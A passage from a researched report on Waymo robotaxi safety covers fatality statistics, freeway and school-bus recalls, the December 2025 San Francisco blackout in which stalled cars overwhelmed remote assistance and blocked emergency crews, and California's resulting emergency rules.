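The actual number through June 2026 was two. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a Texas injury lawyer's review of federal records, lists a pile-up in San Francisco in January 2025 and a motorcycle crash in Tempe, Arizona, that September. In Tempe, the motorcycle hit the back corner of a slowing Waymo, and a second vehicle then struck the rider. A third death followed in Dallas in August 2026, after the mileage count ends. Police said an SUV had thrown a pedestrian into the path of an empty Waymo. The records don't establish that a Waymo caused any of the three.

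Two deaths against 3.4 expected is encouraging but very weak evidence that Waymos are less deadly than human drivers. If Waymos were as deadly as the average American driver, chance alone would still produce two or fewer deaths about a third of the time. If they were half as deadly, Waymo would have to drive about 1.3 billion miles, nearly five times its total so far, before a typical result (eight deaths where 16 were expected) could rule out the human rate at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

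The national rate is also a poor match for city driving because it includes fast rural roads, where crashes kill more often. Waymo advises against using national averages. If the right rate for Waymo's streets were half the national rate, the expected number would be 1.7, slightly below the actual count. On the other hand, counting every fatal crash that involves a Waymo biases the comparison somewhat against the company, because a fatal collision between two cars involves two drivers but may add only one death to the national total.

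### Freeways, school buses and the June 2026 hour

On June 5, 2026, Mina Kim hosted *Waymo's Growing Pains* with Jetha and Yahya Abou-Ghazala, who had investigated Waymo for CNN. Two weeks earlier, Waymo had suspended the freeway rides that prompted the November episode.

Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that several Waymo cars had driven into freeway sections closed for construction. One passenger quoted in Barmann's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) said the car "blasted through cones" and described feeling "utterly helpless." Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reported that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles for a software update and resumed freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix at the end of July. Waymo's safety hub covers only surface streets, so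 the crash reductions it reports don't apply to these rides.

Waymo opened its service to everyone in Dallas and Houston in August. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to an October report that the company planned to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars.

Federal regulators were less satisfied. NHTSA had opened an investigation into the Santa Monica crash in January. In November it began examining whether an earlier recall had worked. In that recall, Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with their red lights flashing. Schools had documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, including one in which a Waymo drove on while a student was crossing the street. NHTSA said most of the incidents it was reviewing had occurred after Waymo declared the fix complete. The new inquiry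 covers 2,895 cars, almost three-quarters of the fleet. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Its recall filing reported no collisions (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*, 2026), so the violations behind that recall would not have affected its crash rate.

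## What did Madrigal ask about the Waymos that stalled in the December 2025 blackout?

On January 7, 2026, Madrigal asked his guests whether they were surprised that a power failure had stranded Waymos across San Francisco, and whether the cars' way of calling for help had made it likely. He argued that even safer cars will make new types of mistakes, that stopping may suit one car but not a whole fleet, and that a system that calls for help will overload when every car needs help at once. Later evidence mostly supports him. Waymo says its cars now need less help at dark traffic signals, and California has new emergency rules, but it is still unclear what the cars would do in a major earthquake.

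KQED's computer-generated transcript ends before Supervisor Bilal Mahmood speaks, and searches found no record of the rest, so his views have to come from his other public statements.

### How the cars got stuck

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 PG&E customers, almost a third of the electric utility's customers in San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark. Fortune (2025) described Waymos stopping abruptly with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of intersections.

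Waymo explained the stalls in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages. In December, so many requests arrived together that the staff fell behind, and cars sat in the road waiting for an answer. This explanation puts more weight on Waymo's own caution than on the odd human driving that Templeton, on Forum, blamed for the stalls.

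Waymos crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also had 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, according to company data reported by The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. Waymo told the site that just over 800 of its cars entered the outage zone, so some must have stalled more than once. Some accounts mistakenly reported the stoppages as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

As a made-up example of how quickly such a backlog builds, suppose ten staff can each answer one request a minute, and six requests normally arrive each minute, so nobody waits long. If a blackout raises the number to 15 a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute.

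| Minutes into the surge | Cars waiting | Wait for the next car to ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50 | 5 minutes |
| 20 | 100 | 10 minutes |
| 60 | 300 | 30 minutes |

If requests exceed capacity by half for an hour, a car then waits 30 minutes for an answer that takes one minute. Even if requests then fall back to six a minute, the staff need another 75 minutes to clear the queue.

The size of the fleet limits a real queue, but the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might then have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also speculated that a poor method of sorting requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

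### New types of mistakes

Madrigal's first guest, Joe Eskenazi of Mission Local, conceded that a computer drives better than a person who checks text messages at the wheel. But he objected to people using "They're safer than humans" as a reason to stop talking about problems that companies could fix. At a city hearing on the blackout two months later, Waymo's first speaker, Michael Magee, similarly began with the company's low rate of serious crashes, which was unrelated to why its cars had blocked the streets.

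Madrigal replied that even if the cars end up safer, they will make new types of mistakes, and people are used to the human ones. The blackout is a good example. A human driver may misjudge a dark intersection, but hundreds of Waymos stopped and waited for the same office to respond.

The conversation then moved to animals and people trapped under cars. Madrigal said that lidar gives robotaxis a precise view into the distance but that "there's nothing under the car to sense anything." No technical document found for this report confirms or refutes this for Waymo's cars. Even if he is right, extra sensors might not be enough. In 2023, a Cruise car's camera picked up the legs of the pedestrian trapped under it, but the software failed to recognize them.

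### One car and a whole fleet

Jeffrey Tumlin, the city's former transportation director, was not surprised by the stalls. He said the city had spent six years asking robotaxi companies what their cars would do after an earthquake, with the power and cell networks down, rubble in the roads and fires burning. He said the answer so far was that the cars would stop where they were and wait for rescue.

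Madrigal thought stopping was clearly right for an individual vehicle in most cases, but said it had "second-order consequences" when a whole fleet did it. Tumlin said a human driver in trouble is expected to reach a minimal-risk condition, which takes account of other road users and so rules out stopping in the middle of an intersection. He thought the industry had defined safety as avoiding collisions, which makes stopping anywhere the best thing a car can do. Transit agencies and scooter companies, by contrast, track dozens of kinds of safety and publish the data.

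Tumlin was right that crash rates don't measure the harm a stalled car can do without a collision. But he overstated the incentive, because a car that stops in traffic can cause a collision. Templeton recalled that Waymo's engineers learned early that cars must drive assertively at four-way stops.

Smith argued that a car that pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, is arguably only "level 3" under the industry standard SAE J3016. A level 3 vehicle can rely on a person to take over, while a "level 4" vehicle must be able to reach a minimal-risk condition without human help. He wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as minimal risk.

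### Phoning home

Brad Templeton, who had worked at Waymo years earlier, said he was surprised, because the company has teams that simulate disasters. He said the cars reacted as if the humans had "all gone crazy" and called Waymo for help at the same time, and the company didn't have enough people to answer. Madrigal then asked whether a system in which cars call for help when they get in trouble would always produce more calls than the staff could take in a general emergency. Templeton agreed that Waymo had made a mistake by not expecting the surge.

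This was Madrigal's strongest point. A company can manage with a small support staff as long as its cars run into trouble at different times. In March, KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43. That may be plenty on a normal day, but in a blackout hundreds of cars have the same problem within hours.

However, the overload was not inevitable, because Waymo can also reduce the number of calls, and says it has. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said the company can now alert its cars to a regional outage so that they don't need to contact remote assistance at dark signals, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The alert would not help if something nobody had planned for confused many cars at once.

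Templeton saw the blackout as a lesson that did fairly little harm before "the Big One." He thought people should judge robotaxis by how they adapt and improve rather than by their mistakes. "Well, maybe we judge them on both things, actually," Madrigal said. That seems right, especially for earthquakes, where a company may not get a chance to practice. Madrigal had opened the hour with a similar argument from a Carnegie Mellon professor he didn't name, probably Philip Koopman. The professor said that after a failed response to a blackout, regulators would be derelict if they didn't demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

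### Was anyone in danger?

Templeton also said that, as far as he could tell, nobody was really in danger during the blackout, but the city's evidence contradicts him. According to SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency staff called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Mahmood told KQED that Mayor Daniel Lurie had to call Waymo's leaders personally to get the cars moved so that emergency vehicles could reach the substation.

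None of these accounts mentions anyone hurt by the delays, but a 40-minute ambulance delay is dangerous even if the patient recovers.

Most of these details came out after the broadcast, but the general problem was already public. On December 22, Mahmood said the stalled cars had severely affected the fire department's ability to respond quickly, according to KALW's *SF Supervisor calls for hearing on Waymo stoppage* (2025). He may well have said so on Forum after the break.

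Two days after the Forum hour, Waymo told a CPUC conference that its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances." Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo's representative would not say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. A judge later reprimanded Waymo for the refusal, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Mahmood made the number public at the March hearing: 1,593 stoppages.

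### The March 2026 hearing

Mahmood had called the hearing, which a Board of Supervisors committee held on March 2. He compared Waymos to Cinderella's carriages, which could turn into pumpkins without warning, and called the fleet a potentially unprecedented vulnerability for the city's emergency response. But because the state regulates Waymo, the supervisors could only question the company in public.

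Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, apologized for the poor communication. He said Waymo had initially kept service running so that passengers could reach their destinations. The company had also relied on PG&E's estimates of when the power would return, which proved too optimistic. Waymo said it had since updated its software, trained its hotline staff further and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Cooper said a line of communication would now always be open for large events.

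The supervisors got fewer answers about capacity. Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on operators in the Philippines during a local emergency, and Jain replied that their location had made no difference in December. Jain's answer is plausible, since the backlog came from the number of requests. But Cooper couldn't say how many staff Waymo had added for future surges. He also wouldn't commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" alerts into Waymo's software, though he was willing to discuss it.

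Both sides agreed that the city's first responders should not have to move stalled cars. Waymo counted 62 times during the blackout when its roadside crews or tow trucks manually retrieved a car, and two when first responders moved one. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, said her colleagues were becoming "default roadside assistance."

### Do robots repeat their mistakes?

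Templeton told Madrigal that "robots don't make the same mistake twice," or at least that their programmers fix a problem once they learn of it. This may be true of dark traffic signals, but searches found no later blackout in San Francisco large enough to test the fix.

In November, months after the recall meant to fix the problem with freeway construction zones, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The DMV barred the company from California's freeways from November 11, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrections, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo pointed out that the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). That is reassuring, but the cars had still repeated the mistake.

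As in the blackout, Waymos got stuck on San Francisco streets on July 4, 2026, this time in traffic from the more than 100,000 people who came for the fireworks. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that some idled until their batteries ran out and then blocked the road for hours. The city's transit agency also apologized for its own failures that day.

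Waymo adapted faster to bad weather. In mid-November, it paused service after several of its cars got stuck on flooded San Francisco streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The following Monday, it stopped service at 4 a.m., before the next storms, according to Barmann (2026) in *Monday Morning Headlines*.

This is the kind of improvement Templeton hoped for, but it works by taking the cars off the road. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco (*San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026) that restrictions during major events could only be a short-term answer, because janitors and emergency-room staff still need to travel. Waymo also can't suspend service before an earthquake, because earthquakes can't be forecast.

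### Rules for the next emergency

California has since adopted some of the requirements that the blackout showed were missing. A 2024 state law, AB 1777, had already called for a fast hotline for first responders. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced detailed rules on April 28. The emergency provisions took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

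| New requirement | What happened in the blackout |
| --- | --- |
| Respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds | A dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes |
| Direct cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order | Waymos blocked firefighters responding to two fires |
| Give first responders access to a manual override | First responders had to move at least two cars |
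| Report immobilized vehicles to the state | Waymo at first withheld the number of stoppages |

The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, so cars stuck in a jam could take much longer to leave. The rules also let the DMV restrict how many cars a company operates, where it operates them, or in what weather, without suspending its whole permit. The freeway ban in November was this kind of restriction.

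The rules had an early test on July 4, three days after the emergency provisions took effect. In a letter to the state's transportation secretary, Lurie cited reports that the manual overrides "did not work as designed." He asked for working overrides, more openness around major events and proof that robotaxi systems can handle large incidents.

Other proposals followed that month. A San Francisco supervisor wanted to fine companies whose cars interfere with emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). Congressman Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to set national procedures for robotaxis at emergency scenes (Maxwell, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*, 2026). The CPUC was still working on new rules at the end of October (KQED, *California Lawmakers and Drivers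 Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*).

An earthquake could cut off the wireless communications that many of these measures depend on, including remote assistance, Waymo's outage alerts and any order to leave an emergency zone. Smith warned that Waymos could not receive remote help if all wireless communications failed, though he had not asked whether the company had a backup. A working manual override would still help, but someone would have to reach each car and move it when the city would need its first responders elsewhere. Searches found no public plan from Waymo for an earthquake that takes down the cell network, the situation Tumlin said the city had been asking about for six years.
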